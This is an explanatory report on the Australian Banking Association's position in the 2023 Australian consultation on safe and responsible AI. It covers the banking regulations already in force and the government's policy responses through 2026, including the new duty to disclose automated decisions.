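# The Australian Banking Association's response to the 2023 Safe and Responsible AI consultation

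## What was the 2023 consultation, and which rules already applied to banks?

The Australian Banking Association (ABA) is the industry association that represents Australian banks in public policy. In 2023 it made a submission to a federal government consultation on artificial intelligence, which the Department of Industry, Science and Resources ran from 1 June to 4 August under the title *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*. The department wanted to know whether existing law dealt adequately with the risks of AI and, if not, what kind of rules the country should add. Australia had no AI-specific statute at the time. Banks nevertheless worked under a dense body of rules on risk, lending, privacy and discrimination, most of which made no mention of the technology a bank might use. (The American Bankers Association, which shares the abbreviation, is a different body and took no part in these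 events.)

### Why the government consulted in June 2023

The 2023 consultation was the second on AI in two years. In March 2022, a taskforce in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet consulted on AI and automated decision-making, the use of software to make all or a substantial part of a decision, such as whether to approve a loan. The Australian Banking Association (2022) replied on 20 May 2022, the day before an election that changed the government. The taskforce had planned a discussion paper on possible reforms, but it never appeared, according to *Momentum is building again for AI regulation in Australia* (2023) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

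By mid-2023, AI had become a far more prominent subject. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources invited comment in *Responsible AI Australia have your say* (2023), citing ChatGPT's impact over the previous six months and the new governance arrangements that other countries were considering. The European Union and Canada were drafting AI laws. Singapore preferred voluntary measures, and the United Kingdom had issued principles for its existing regulators to apply. Australia had so far relied on its 2019 AI Ethics Framework, eight voluntary principles that the government had tested with large companies, including the Commonwealth Bank and National Australia Bank (NAB).

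The government also had an economic motive. Australian businesses were slow to adopt AI, which ministers blamed largely on a lack of trust. When he launched the paper, Ed Husic, the industry and science minister, spoke in *Safe and responsible AI* of building public confidence in the technology and asked whether existing safeguards were fit for purpose. On the same day he released a companion report on generative AI from the National Science and Technology Council, the government's scientific advisory body.

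The department first set a deadline of 26 July and later moved it to 4 August, though many summaries still give the earlier date. The Australian Banking Association (ABA) lists its AI submission under 15 August 2023 on its *Submissions* page, after the consultation had closed, but that is probably the day the ABA posted it. The same page lists a climate submission under 25 August, even though its title has a February 2023 date.

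### What the department asked

As the law firm Cornwalls explained in *Mind the Gap* (2023), "AI" in the discussion paper ranged from simple rule-based algorithms to neural networks, and the department also considered automated decisions that involved no AI. The discussion could therefore cover a bank's long-established credit-scoring software as well as a new chatbot. The Australian Government (2023) excluded the labour market, national security, intellectual property and purely military uses from the consultation's scope.

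Cornwalls reproduced all 20 consultation questions. In question 2, the most central, the department asked which risks existing regulation did not cover and what action might reduce them. Other questions dealt with transparency, bans, coordination within government, and whether public bodies and private firms should face different rules.

In its 20 questions, the department asked only indirectly whether each industry's regulator should take charge of AI in that industry. It asked when generic solutions worked better than technology-specific ones (question 8) and whether a risk-based approach suited some sectors more than others (question 16). It also asked how to fit such an approach into existing assessment and risk-management processes without duplication (question 18), a practical matter for a bank with a large compliance department.

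The law firm DLA Piper, in *AI in Australia* (2023), described a choice between centralised and decentralised regulation. In a centralised system like the EU's, a single AI law covers every industry. Such a law can impose duties before harm occurs, but it may fit particular industries badly or conflict with laws they already follow. In a decentralised, or sectoral, system, a banking regulator can write rules for the ways banks use AI. But general-purpose AI is difficult to regulate this way because it crosses industry boundaries, and someone must first check which harms existing law already covers (a gap analysis). DLA Piper favoured the sectoral route because it considered it less likely to stifle innovation.

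Whether rules should be binding was a separate issue, since either system can contain voluntary or compulsory measures. The department set out its options on a scale from voluntary to compulsory, which Mellis and Thomas (2023) described for the law firm MinterEllison in *An AI balancing act*. Legislation was at the compulsory end. Industry codes could be voluntary or "co-regulatory", meaning that an industry writes the code and a statute supplies the penalties. Technical standards and testing schemes could also begin as guidance and become law later. In question 20 the department asked whether a risk-based approach should be voluntary or mandatory, and whether it should apply to the developers of AI systems, the organisations that deploy them, or both. The choice between developers and deployers matters to banks because they often buy software built by other companies.

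### The draft risk tiers

The paper included a draft of the risk-based approach as an attachment. An organisation would assess each use of AI, place it in one of three tiers according to the harm it could do, and meet the requirements for that tier. The table combines accounts by Mellis and Thomas and by the law firm Sidley in *Australian Government Commences Public Consultation on National Regulatory Framework* (2023).

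| Tier | Possible impact | Examples | Draft requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Minor: limited, reversible or brief | Spam filters, general chatbots, automated business processes | Basic self-assessment, user training, internal monitoring and documentation |
| Medium | High: ongoing and difficult to reverse | Assessing a loan applicant's creditworthiness, evaluating job candidates and staff | Fuller self-assessment, meaningful points of human involvement, recurring training, frequent monitoring |
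| High | Very high: systemic, irreversible or perpetual | Surgical robots, self-driving cars | The most onerous duties, including external audits |

The middle tier explicitly included lending, the core business of a retail bank. A bank that used AI to assess loan applications would have had to involve people at meaningful points and review the system frequently, but it would not have needed the external audits required in the top tier. The same bank's spam filter would have faced very few requirements. The proposal was a draft for comment without legal force, and the department asked respondents whether they supported its elements.

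### The ABA and its interest in the outcome

The ABA had 20 member banks in 2023. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the national competition regulator, named them all in its *Draft Determination* (2023) on an unrelated plan for banks to cooperate against scams. The members included the four largest banks (ANZ, Commonwealth Bank, NAB and Westpac), regional lenders such as Bendigo and Adelaide Bank, and the Australian arms of foreign groups such as HSBC, ING and J.P. Morgan. A separate body, the Customer Owned Banking Association, represents mutual lenders, many of them small, so the ABA did not represent the whole industry. The ACCC described the ABA's work as providing analysis, advice and advocacy for banks and contributing to public policy on financial services.

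According to the Australian Banking Association's *Weekly Update* (2023) of 11 August, 98.9% of customer interactions with banks took place through apps or online, so any general duty on automated systems would affect most of a bank's dealings with its customers. The same bulletin quoted Nicholas Giurietto, the ABA's head of future policy, as telling a Canberra conference that "AI will require a rethink of regulatory models". He was speaking on a panel about AI in the public sector, and the remark is too general to count as a position on bank regulation. In its submission that month, the ABA called for a "considered and efficient" approach from government.

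### Rules in force in August 2023

Australian banks have two main regulators. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) oversees the safety and soundness of banks, insurers and pension funds. It issues legally binding prudential standards and can enforce them through directions and extra capital requirements. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) regulates companies' conduct and protects consumers of financial services. A faulty lending model could concern APRA because bad loans weaken the bank, and ASIC because they hurt borrowers.

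The broadest of APRA's standards is *Prudential Standard CPS 220 Risk Management*, which APRA first made in December 2014. It requires a bank to have systems to identify, measure, monitor and control every material risk that could affect its ability to meet its obligations to depositors, and the board is ultimately responsible. CPS 220 is technology-neutral, so a bank had to manage a material risk created by an AI system like any other. The board must also approve a risk management strategy, and the bank must notify APRA when it finds that its risk management framework does not adequately address a material risk.

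APRA's *Prudential Standard CPS 234 Information Security*, which took effect on 1 July 2019, requires a bank to keep its security capability in proportion to the threats it faces. This extends to information that outside suppliers manage for the bank, which would include customer data sent to an AI vendor. The bank must report a material security incident to APRA as soon as possible and within 72 hours, according to *72 hours and counting*, on the legal news site Mondaq. The standard covers the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, so other rules cover unfair treatment of applicants by a secure AI model.

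ASIC administers most of those other rules. Under the Corporations Act 2001, the holder of a financial services licence must do all things necessary to provide its services "efficiently, honestly and fairly". The National Consumer Credit Protection Act 2009 governs lending to individuals. Before it grants a loan, a bank must make reasonable inquiries about the customer's needs and finances, take reasonable steps to verify the answers, and assess whether the loan would be unsuitable. The licensed lender is responsible for meeting these requirements, whatever software it uses to make the assessment. A borrower can ask for a written copy of the assessment, but the Act doesn't give that right to an applicant the bank turns down.

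Commentators on the discussion paper often cited the Australian Consumer Law as a check on misleading conduct involving AI. For financial services, the equivalent prohibitions are in the ASIC Act 2001, which ASIC enforces. A bank whose chatbot misled a customer about a loan would therefore answer mainly to ASIC rather than the ACCC.

The Privacy Act 1988 controls how organisations collect, use and disclose personal information, including information they use to train or run an AI system. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner enforces it. DLA Piper gave the example of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that scraped people's images from the internet. The office found that Clearview had breached the Act and ordered it to stop collecting the images and destroy those it held. The Act also has special provisions on credit reports that apply to banks. In August 2023 it contained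 no general right to an explanation of an automated decision.

Federal statutes on race, sex, disability and age prohibit discrimination in the supply of services, including banking. A person who believes a bank has discriminated on a ground these statutes cover can complain to the Australian Human Rights Commission, which tries to conciliate, and can go to court if that fails. DLA Piper pointed out that a person refused a home loan by an algorithm may have no way to discover that bias played a part. In September 2023, after the consultation had closed, the commission and NAB published the *Human Rights Impact Assessment Tool*, which deals specifically with AI in banks. The tool is guidance and adds no legal duty.

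The Banking Executive Accountability Regime also made individual executives answerable. It had applied to the largest banks since 1 July 2018 and to the rest since 1 July 2019. A bank had to register its directors and senior executives with APRA, assign each a defined area of responsibility, and defer part of their variable pay. One of these areas had to be information management, including IT systems. APRA could disqualify an executive who failed in their duties under the regime.

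None of these rules dealt specifically with AI. In *Australia: Regulating AI* (2023), a commentary in the National Law Review, lawyers expected APRA and ASIC to treat AI much like any other tool, with the firm responsible for the system and its results, and for checking it before use and monitoring it afterwards. This was a legal opinion and did not bind either regulator.

### Rules still to start

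Two important changes were coming when the consultation closed. One was CPS 230, APRA's standard on operational risk, which covers failures of systems, processes and suppliers. APRA finalised the text in July 2023. It had first planned to start the standard on 1 January 2024 but delayed it until 1 July 2025, as the law firm Piper Alderman reported in *APRA releases final version of new operational risk management prudential standard*. For existing supplier contracts, the new requirements would apply from the next renewal or from 1 July 2026, whichever came earlier.

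CPS 230 requires a bank to identify its critical operations, set limits on how much disruption it will tolerate in them, and manage the suppliers they depend on. An AI vendor or cloud provider could be one of those suppliers. The older outsourcing standard, CPS 231, stayed in force until CPS 230 took effect, as the Australian Banking Association (ABA) acknowledged in October 2023 when it wrote to APRA about the draft guidance. The ABA also reported that some suppliers would not share information needed under CPS 230, such as their business continuity plans, because they considered it commercially sensitive.

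The other change, which concerned executives, was the Financial Accountability Regime. It was to replace the existing banking scheme, cover insurers and pension funds as well, and add ASIC as joint administrator with APRA. In August 2023 the bill was still before Parliament, and the ABA was commenting on the detailed rules the two regulators had drafted. Parliament passed the bill on 5 September, and the regime began for banks on 15 March 2024.

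A review of the Privacy Act by the Attorney-General's Department had proposed that organisations disclose in their privacy policies when they use personal information in significant automated decisions, and that individuals gain a right to ask how such decisions are made. Banks did not yet have to comply with either proposal when the ABA made its submission.

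## What did the ABA ask for, and why?

The ABA's 2023 submission does not appear to be publicly available in full, but the association posted a three-sentence summary on its members' portal. The best guide to its reasoning is the longer submission it made to the previous AI consultation in May 2022. That was six months before the release of ChatGPT, so the arguments reflect the ABA's thinking at that time.

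### The 2023 summary

The Australian Banking Association called for a "considered and efficient" approach. In its summary, it said that banks had a history of using technology to improve customer service and make banking more secure. It also said it was still developing its understanding of AI's potential uses, the impact of some of those uses, and what governance would be fit for purpose.

The ABA was still working out which rules would suit AI. That gave it reason to want the government to move slowly, although the same uncertainty could also justify early safeguards. In the summary, the ABA did not say which conclusion it drew, and it gave no view on the draft risk tiers, whether rules should be binding, or who should enforce them.

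The portal labels the submission "Private", but every other entry on the page has the same label, including a submission on interest rate risk that the Australian Banking Association also lists on its public website. The label is therefore poor evidence that banks wanted to keep their views on AI secret.

### Existing law first

In the Australian Banking Association's *Positioning Australia as a leader in digital economy regulation* (2022), its policy director, Rhonda Luo, warned that any government response to AI would enter an "already crowded regulatory environment". AI policy overlapped with privacy, data access, competition law and the debate over digital platforms, and banks also had prudential and conduct rules for every part of their business. The ABA therefore wanted the government to treat AI as an issue for the whole economy rather than as a new type of product.

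The ABA proposed that the government first settle its principles for AI, such as fairness and transparency, and then check whether existing law already dealt with each of them. It suggested looking at privacy, cyber security, competition, consumer protection and discrimination law. Where those laws covered an issue, the government would revise them or remove inconsistencies between them. It would consider a new measure only if a clear gap remained, and even then the measure might be guidance on the voluntary AI Ethics Principles instead of legislation.

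The ABA saw no case for new general legislation on AI and automated decisions "absent the gap analysis", which left room for new law if the analysis found gaps. It is unclear how much this concedes, because the ABA did not say who would carry out the analysis, how long it would take or how serious a gap would have to be to justify legislation. Without a deadline, the analysis could delay legislation indefinitely.

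Even if the government found a gap, the ABA wanted it to weigh other considerations before acting. Businesses may already have commercial and reputational reasons to use AI responsibly, and a badly designed rule could discourage uses that help customers. An Australian company that buys AI from a vendor may also lack the bargaining power to get what a new rule requires.

The Australian Banking Association's *Automated Decision Making and AI Regulation* (2022), its public summary of the submission, puts simplifying existing law first. The main example in the full text is the treatment of personal data. The Privacy Act stops protecting information once an organisation has de-identified it, which means removing or altering the details that point to a particular person. The review of the Act had proposed a stricter test that would require organisations to "anonymise" the data. The ABA said that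 industry understood de-identification and that the new term would cause confusion. It also expected companies to respond by aggregating more of their data, which would leave less detail for AI systems to use. Banks had a direct interest in keeping the simpler rule because it was also less strict.

The ABA also wanted help complying with the Privacy Act. It asked the government to give the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner a clear mandate to explain how organisations could use AI lawfully. Its model was Norway, where the data protection authority runs a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which developers build a system with the regulator's advice. They use workshops to work through vague legal requirements such as "privacy by design". The sandbox then produces a detailed report and project plans for other organisations to learn from.

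Finally, the ABA asked that any intervention, even non-binding guidance, fit with the rules for each sector and build on existing good practice. This would make banks less likely to face a separate set of AI requirements on top of the requirements that APRA and ASIC already enforced.

### Person or machine, bank or non-bank

The ABA asked for equal treatment in two ways. The first concerns whether a person or a machine makes a decision. A law that doesn't require paper or a manual process is technology-neutral in a limited sense, but its wording may still assume that a person deals with the customer. The ABA said such wording held back automation and recommended that the government review and amend legislation to make it neutral between people and machines.

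Here the ABA was asking for the law to change, but it named no specific provision. That makes it difficult to tell how many laws it had in mind, or whether some of them required a human decision-maker for a good reason.

The other sense concerns the type of company. Under "same risk, same rules", an AI requirement would apply to every business whose activity created the risk, even if that activity was not already regulated. The ABA's examples were automated credit decisions and AI that steers customers towards particular products. Banks stood to gain because they compete with less regulated companies. Customers could also gain, since their protection would depend less on which lender they chose.

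The principle is hard to combine with the request to follow sector rules. If a bank and a non-bank lender use the same model to assess consumer loans, ASIC's lending rules apply to both, but APRA's risk management standard applies only to the bank. To treat them equally, the government would have to extend some of the bank's duties to the non-bank lender or rely on laws that already bind both. The ABA preferred to rely on existing general legislation. This works only if that legislation is adequate, which the gap analysis was meant to test.

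### One loan, refused by an officer or by a model

Suppose a self-employed woman applies to a bank for a $30,000 loan. In one case, a loan officer reads her file and refuses. In the other, she applies online and a model rejects her application within seconds. The Australian Human Rights Commission uses the second case, the automatic refusal of online credit, as its example of a decision with a "legal or similarly significant effect".

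Under the ABA's approach, the bank has the same obligations whether an officer or a model makes the decision. It must inquire into the customer's finances, must not discriminate unlawfully, and should give her a way to challenge a refusal. The ABA accepted that a model might reach a different result from an officer, and said that the model's result might sometimes reflect the customer's circumstances more accurately.

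Neutrality does not determine how much protection she gets. She had no right to a copy of the bank's assessment because the bank refused her application, and neutrality alone would not give her one.

Under the government's draft risk tiers, the officer's refusal would have created no new duties, while the model would have had to meet the middle tier's requirements. The ABA's 2022 principle counts against this distinction. Whether it is justified depends on whether a model's refusal creates problems that an officer's does not.

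One possible difference is opacity. A manager can ask the officer why she refused the loan. Her answer may be incomplete or dishonest, but it may be impossible to get any intelligible reason from a complex model. Weatherall, Cellard and colleagues (2023), writing for a national research centre on automated decision-making, warned in *ADM+S submission to the Safe and responsible AI in Australia discussion paper* that one AI output in a hundred could differ from the others with no obvious rationale.

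In 2022 the ABA said that automation should not produce a "black box". It said customers should have adequate transparency and be able to escalate or challenge a decision, but businesses should not have to expose proprietary algorithms. These aims are often compatible. A bank can tell an applicant that it refused her because of her irregular income without publishing its code. But the ABA did not discuss cases where the bank's own staff cannot work out the reason, so that protecting the algorithm is no longer the main obstacle to explaining the decision.

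Scale is a stronger objection. A prejudiced officer harms the applicants whose files she handles, but a bank that builds the same prejudice into a model may apply it to every applicant. Weatherall and colleagues saw the scale and speed of potential harm as a strong argument for requiring developers to reduce risks before they release a system. ASIC (2024) warned that AI could amplify existing risks to consumers, including bias, and introduce new ones.

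The ABA observed that human decisions, like those made by AI, can be biased or inconsistent. It said that holding companies to the same outcomes for both might mean identifying a pattern of poor results caused by biases in a model. A single model is easier to test than hundreds of officers. But if the bank or its regulator waits for a pattern to appear in real decisions, many customers will already have suffered. The 2022 submission contains no specific proposal for testing models before launch.

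The applicant would also struggle to prove bias, since she would probably need to know how the bank treated comparable people. An applicant refused by an officer has much the same difficulty, although the officer may have said or written something revealing. Weatherall and colleagues asked whether the law should impose a positive duty to deploy only non-discriminatory systems, so that less would depend on individuals detecting bias. They also wanted to give advocacy groups more ways to enforce the law, and to reconsider who should bear the burden of proof when several companies contribute to an AI system.

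The ABA's proposed right to challenge a decision would help a customer who already suspected a mistake more than one who had no access to the evidence. The same legal duty could apply in both loan cases and still be harder to enforce in the one decided by a model.

The ABA said that staff could often care for vulnerable customers better than AI could, because automating that work has cost and privacy implications. But it opposed treating vulnerability as a sufficient reason to prohibit or limit AI, and preferred to build on existing arrangements such as the Banking Code of Practice.

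Despite their objections, Weatherall and colleagues agreed with the ABA that rules should target activities and outcomes instead of a particular technology. They cited Robodebt, an automated government scheme that raised unlawful debts against welfare recipients. It used basic, decades-old technology, so a framework limited to AI would have missed it. A business might also avoid such a framework by arguing that its software was not AI. The researchers still found gaps in Australian law and supported new duties at the design stage. They thus separated the ABA's call for technology-neutral rules from its claim that the government should look first to existing rules.

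### Other submissions in 2023

In *AI regulation in Australia*, a review for the consultancy Deloitte, Bartlett counted 510 submissions, of which the department published 447. In the selection she examined, finance-sector respondents wanted the government to assess existing law before introducing new legislation, and they asked for consistency among domestic regulators.

The Australian Payments Network (AusPayNet) was the finance body closest to the ABA's 2022 position. Its *Consultation Safe and Responsible AI in Australia* (2023) proposed a system like the one planned in the UK, in which each regulator would apply a common set of principles within its own field. AusPayNet generally supported "same risk, same regulation", but pointed out that risk depends on context, since facial recognition is less dangerous when it authorises a phone payment than when it is used for public surveillance.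 It worried that three fixed risk tiers could hinder innovation. It also argued against some transparency rules because publishing the details of a fraud-detection system could help criminals evade it.

AusPayNet conceded more than the ABA had in 2022. It acknowledged that AI might create risks that existing frameworks could not easily address. It also thought many organisations probably lacked the knowledge or tools to meet even their existing obligations when using AI.

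By contrast, the Australian Financial Markets Association (AFMA) reported no known regulatory gaps in wholesale markets in *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2023), and called voluntary tools sufficient for its members at that time. It rejected the idea that transparency is always beneficial and said that scale should not be assumed to create additional problems. It compared the opacity of neural networks to that of human brains, and suggested testing their results much as an examiner tests a candidate for a professional qualification.

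AFMA supported a clear separation between wholesale and retail uses of AI because their risks differ. Its finding of no gaps therefore has little relevance to a consumer who has been refused a loan. Its warning about coordination is more relevant to banks. AFMA said several regulators had written inconsistent cyber security standards for similar data, and it wanted to avoid the same result with AI.

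National Australia Bank (NAB), one of the ABA's largest members, also made its own submission. According to HSF Kramer (2023), a law firm that reviewed a sample of the published responses, NAB wanted the government to harmonise existing laws and make businesses more aware of how those laws applied to AI. NAB would support AI-specific rules where existing law left a material risk uncovered, but only to the extent needed to close the gap.

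The Law Council of Australia's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia* took a position between the finance industry and consumer advocates. It favoured a precautionary approach where evidence showed that existing law was insufficient. In those cases, the council wanted the government to expand current legislation and add targeted new laws where necessary, rather than rely on a voluntary code alone. But it opposed a comprehensive AI Act.

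The consumer group CHOICE wanted that kind of economy-wide law. Its *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia* (2023) called for restrictions and bans on high-risk uses, and for an AI Commissioner with power to seek civil and criminal penalties. Businesses would have to give the commissioner impact assessments of high-risk systems, and a public register would show details of them. The commissioner could also intervene in the market, much as ASIC can ban a financial product likely to cause significant harm to consumers.

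CHOICE still wanted existing regulators to enforce current laws. But it objected that sector rules alone would give consumers piecemeal protection, especially in new fields such as financial technology, and that companies could design their practices to fall outside those rules. This is close to the reasoning behind "same risk, same rules". Both organisations wanted consistent requirements for different kinds of business, but the ABA expected existing general law to achieve this, while CHOICE thought technology-neutral laws might not adequately address some characteristics of AI.

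### How much of the 2022 position carried into 2023

In its submissions in both years, the ABA stressed banks' experience with technology and wanted any regulation to be fit for purpose. A "considered and efficient" approach could easily include analysing gaps in existing law and simplifying it, and could also include a modest new statute.

The ABA's summary of its 2023 submission includes none of the specific requests it made in 2022. The summary's length does not fully explain this, because the ABA's summary of its 2022 submission was also short but gave the main recommendations. The 2023 submission may have been more tentative, perhaps because generative AI had made the subject less familiar, or the ABA may have written a vaguer summary.

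The positions of NAB and AusPayNet make it plausible that the Australian Banking Association (ABA) still preferred existing law in 2023, but neither organisation spoke for the ABA. The ABA's most recent summary, from October 2026, does not settle the question, because in that summary the ABA asked a parliamentary committee to recommend a framework that "manages risk and maximises opportunity" without specifying whether this should involve new legislation.

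## How did the government respond in January 2024 and afterwards?

The government published its interim response on 17 January 2024, five months after the ABA's submission. It concluded that existing law probably did not deal adequately with the risks of AI, and it began work on binding rules for the most dangerous uses. In December 2025 it set those rules aside and relied on existing law instead. During 2026 it promised new legislation after all, but mainly for data centres and for companies that develop the most advanced models. For banks, the most direct legal change so far is a duty to disclose automated decisions, which starts on 10 December 2026.

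### The interim response

Over 20% of the submissions came from individuals, according to the Australian Government's summary. Officials also heard from 345 people at virtual town halls and more than 200 at roundtables.

The Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024) does not mention the ABA. It mentions financial services only as an example of an industry with its own laws. This is weak evidence about the ABA's influence, because the government quoted very few respondents by name. One was Insurtech Australia, an insurance technology group, which wanted more public education about AI. The government also based a diagram of AI harms on the submission from ADM+S, the research centre for which Weatherall and colleagues wrote.

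Almost all respondents wanted the government to act, but they disagreed about how. Industry groups generally preferred to strengthen existing laws through amendments or guidance, while consumer and academic groups were more likely to want new laws or an AI Act. The government also reported broad agreement that voluntary commitments were not enough for systems that could cause harm. AFMA was an exception, as it considered voluntary tools sufficient for its members at that time.

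The government's main criticism of existing laws was that they probably did too little to prevent harm from AI. It found that the response after harm occurred also needed more work. It thought the speed and scale of AI made the problem worse, since a system could do irreversible damage before anyone intervened.

### How the response compared with the ABA's position

In 2022 the ABA wanted a gap analysis before any new general law. The interim response contains no such analysis. The government relied largely on submissions, which had identified at least ten legislative frameworks that might need updating or clarification. The response's examples were deepfakes (consumer law), clinical safety (health and privacy law), and the use of creative work to train AI (copyright law).

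None of those examples came from lending, so a bank could accept the general finding and still argue that nobody had demonstrated a gap in credit law. But the criticism about timing does apply to lending. The responsible lending rules protect people who get loans, by requiring banks to check in advance that a loan is suitable. Someone who is refused a loan because of a biased model relies mainly on discrimination law, which usually requires them to complain after the refusal.

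The government and the ABA were further apart on technology neutrality than some commentary suggested. The government committed itself to a risk-based approach, but it attributed the call for neutrality to some of the submissions and left it out of its own five guiding principles. It also wrote that AI's speed and scale might make "an AI-specific response" necessary, which conflicts with the ABA's view that the law should treat a decision the same way whether a person or a machine makes it. The law firm KWM, however, concluded in *Australian Government Interim Response on the regulation of AI* that the government would take a "risk-based, technology-neutral approach".

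The government agreed with the ABA about low-risk AI. It wanted such uses to continue "largely unimpeded" and gave automating internal business processes as an example, which would cover much of a bank's routine software. Many other respondents had asked for the same thing, so there is no reason to credit the ABA with this outcome.

For high-risk uses, the government intended to consult on mandatory guardrails, binding duties to make AI systems safer. They might include:

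- testing by independent experts before and after release, with continuing audits
- telling people when an organisation uses AI, and reporting publicly on a system's limitations and training data
- giving named staff responsibility for AI safety, and training developers and deployers.

Banks already had to make executives accountable for defined areas of their business, so accountability requirements for AI would have been fairly familiar. Public reporting on training data would have been a larger change. In 2022 the ABA would have considered binding duties only where the government found a clear gap.

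The government said it would "look to leverage existing requirements" in high-risk settings that already had mandatory guardrails, a commitment that fitted the ABA's approach well. APRA's risk management rules could have qualified, which might have spared banks a second, overlapping set of duties.

The government had not yet decided whether to amend existing laws or pass a new one, or what counted as high risk. KWM noted that the government's examples of high-risk uses included predicting whether an offender would commit another crime, judging whether someone was suitable for a job, and enabling a car to drive itself, but not lending. The 2023 draft had placed credit assessment in the middle tier, so in January 2024 a bank could not tell whether its lending models would face the new duties.

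### The 2024 guardrails

The government answered some of these questions in September 2024 with a proposals paper, *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings*. It proposed ten guardrails for organisations that develop or deploy high-risk AI. They would have to:

1. assign responsibility for complying with the rules
2. identify and reduce risks
3. manage the quality and origin of data
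4. test models before use and monitor them afterwards
5. keep meaningful human control
6. tell people when AI makes decisions about them or interacts with them
7. let affected people challenge the results
8. share information with other companies in the supply chain
9. keep records that outsiders can check
10. complete an assessment to show that they comply.

Several of these overlapped with what the ABA had supported in 2022. It had said customers should be able to challenge decisions. It had also worried that Australian companies would lack the bargaining power to get information from AI vendors, and a duty on developers to share information would have helped with that. The testing requirement went further than the ABA's 2022 submission.

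The government proposed to define high-risk AI mainly through principles rather than a fixed list. An organisation would consider, among other things, how severe and widespread the harm could be to people's rights, health, safety or legal position, including effects on a person as significant as legal ones. The Australian Human Rights Commission counts an automatic refusal of online credit as such an effect, so a model that decides loan applications would probably have qualified, although the bank would still have had to weigh the severity and extent of the possible harm. If it qualified, lending would have moved from the middle tier of the 2023 draft to the group with the strictest duties.

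The paper set out three ways to put the guardrails into law. The first was for the government to add them to existing legislation, one field at a time. APRA and ASIC could then have fitted them to banking, so this option was closest to the ABA's 2022 position. But different regulators might have written inconsistent rules, as AFMA said they had already done with cyber security.

The second option was a framework law, in which Parliament would define high-risk AI and the guardrails once, then amend other laws so that existing regulators could enforce the guardrails. A bank would have kept its current regulators but faced the same definitions as a hospital or an employer. This might have suited the ABA's call for "same risk, same rules" better than separate amendments, because a non-bank lender using the same model as a bank would also have had to follow the guardrails.

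The third option was a single AI Act for the whole economy, possibly with its own regulator. The Senate's Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence chose this option in November 2024. Its *Final report* (Parliament of Australia, 2024) recommended "new, whole-of-economy, dedicated legislation" for high-risk uses. The committee wanted these uses defined by principles, with a list of examples that explicitly included general-purpose models such as large language models. Many customer chatbots now run on such models. The 2023 draft had put general chatbots in the lowest tier.

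### The return to existing law

The government did not adopt any of the three options. In 2025 the Productivity Commission, its independent adviser on economic policy, recommended against proceeding with mandatory guardrails, according to the law firm White & Case's *Australian AI Update*. The commission wanted the government to finish checking existing laws for gaps before going further, and to treat AI-specific regulation as a last resort.

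The government then published its National AI Plan in December. It decided against a standalone AI law and said existing laws would cover the technology, according to The Guardian's *Labor Rejects Standalone AI Legislation* (2025). The plan concentrated on AI's economic benefits and included a new AI Safety Institute to advise the government. APRA and ASIC would therefore continue to supervise banks' use of AI under their existing powers.

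This was the closest the government had come to the ABA's 2022 position. The Productivity Commission had recommended almost the same sequence as the ABA. But much of Australian industry had asked for this too, and the commission had its own economic reasons. There is no public evidence that the ABA persuaded either the commission or ministers.

The decision to rely on existing laws also did little to address the government's January 2024 finding that those laws were weak at preventing AI harms in advance. Leaving out the guardrails could be reasonable if the government had come to think that the gaps were smaller than it first believed, or that closing them would cost too much, but neither reason would help a borrower whom existing law had failed to protect.

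The Senate committee waited about 16 months for a formal response, which the Australian Government (2026) tabled on 1 April. The government had rejected the kind of law the senators wanted four months earlier, in its National AI Plan. The response described AI as a "powerful general-purpose technology" and compared it with electricity. The comparison suits a policy of relying on existing law, since countries regulate most uses of electricity through rules for particular products and industries. But they also have general safety rules for electricity itself, so the comparison does not settle whether AI needs rules of its own.

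### The duty to disclose automated decisions

One reform went ahead despite these changes because it was part of privacy law. In late 2024 Parliament amended the Privacy Act to require organisations to disclose certain automated decisions in their privacy policies, a requirement that came from the earlier review of the Act. The government had also linked this work to the Robodebt royal commission in its interim response.

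The duty applies when three conditions are met:

- a computer program makes a decision, or does something substantially and directly related to making it
- the decision could reasonably be expected to affect a person's rights or interests significantly
- the program uses personal information about that person.

The organisation must then state what kinds of personal information its programs use and what kinds of decisions they make or help to make. The Act's examples include decisions about access to a significant service, and a loan would normally count as such a service.

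From 10 December 2026, the self-employed woman whose online loan application a model rejects should be able to learn from the bank's privacy policy that software decides such applications and what types of information it uses. The policy will not explain why the model rejected her application. The privacy review had also proposed a right to ask how an automated decision was made, but Parliament did not include that right in the 2024 amendments.

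The duty covers simple, rule-based software as well as AI, so a bank cannot avoid it by arguing that its credit-scoring system is too basic to count. But it does not apply if a loan officer decides without a program's help. The ABA had argued in 2022 for rules that treated people and machines the same, but Parliament chose to treat them differently.

On 29 June 2026 the Australian Banking Association (ABA) listed feedback on the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner's draft guidance for organisations subject to the duty. The one-line description of the feedback gives its subject but not the ABA's view. The ABA had asked in 2022 for the commissioner's office to explain how businesses could use AI lawfully, so it had wanted guidance of this kind, but it may not have been satisfied with the draft or have supported the duty itself.

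### New legislation in 2026

The government shifted its focus to the companies that build AI. On 15 July 2026 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced Australian Standards for AI in a speech at the University of Sydney. In *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese (2026) described the new framework as "clear, consistent and mandatory". He said the government's response had until then been "issue-by-issue, sector by sector", and he set up an Office of AI in his department to coordinate it.

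Neither the speech nor the accompanying media release by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, *AI in Australia's interests*, contained a proposal to change how APRA or ASIC supervise banks. The release dealt mostly with large data centres, which would have to underwrite their own new power supply and use water efficiently. The government also promised that creators would control whether companies could train AI on their work. Albanese said the government did not intend to legislate for "every possible eventuality or risk".

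Lawyers differed over how large a change this was. White & Case subtitled its analysis "Australia changes course". Maddocks' *Commonwealth Government announces Australian Standards for AI* (2026) presented the standards as building on some of the National AI Plan's objectives. Both descriptions are defensible for technology companies, which faced binding rules that the plan had not imposed. For a bank that buys AI and does not run large data centres, Maddocks' reading is more accurate.

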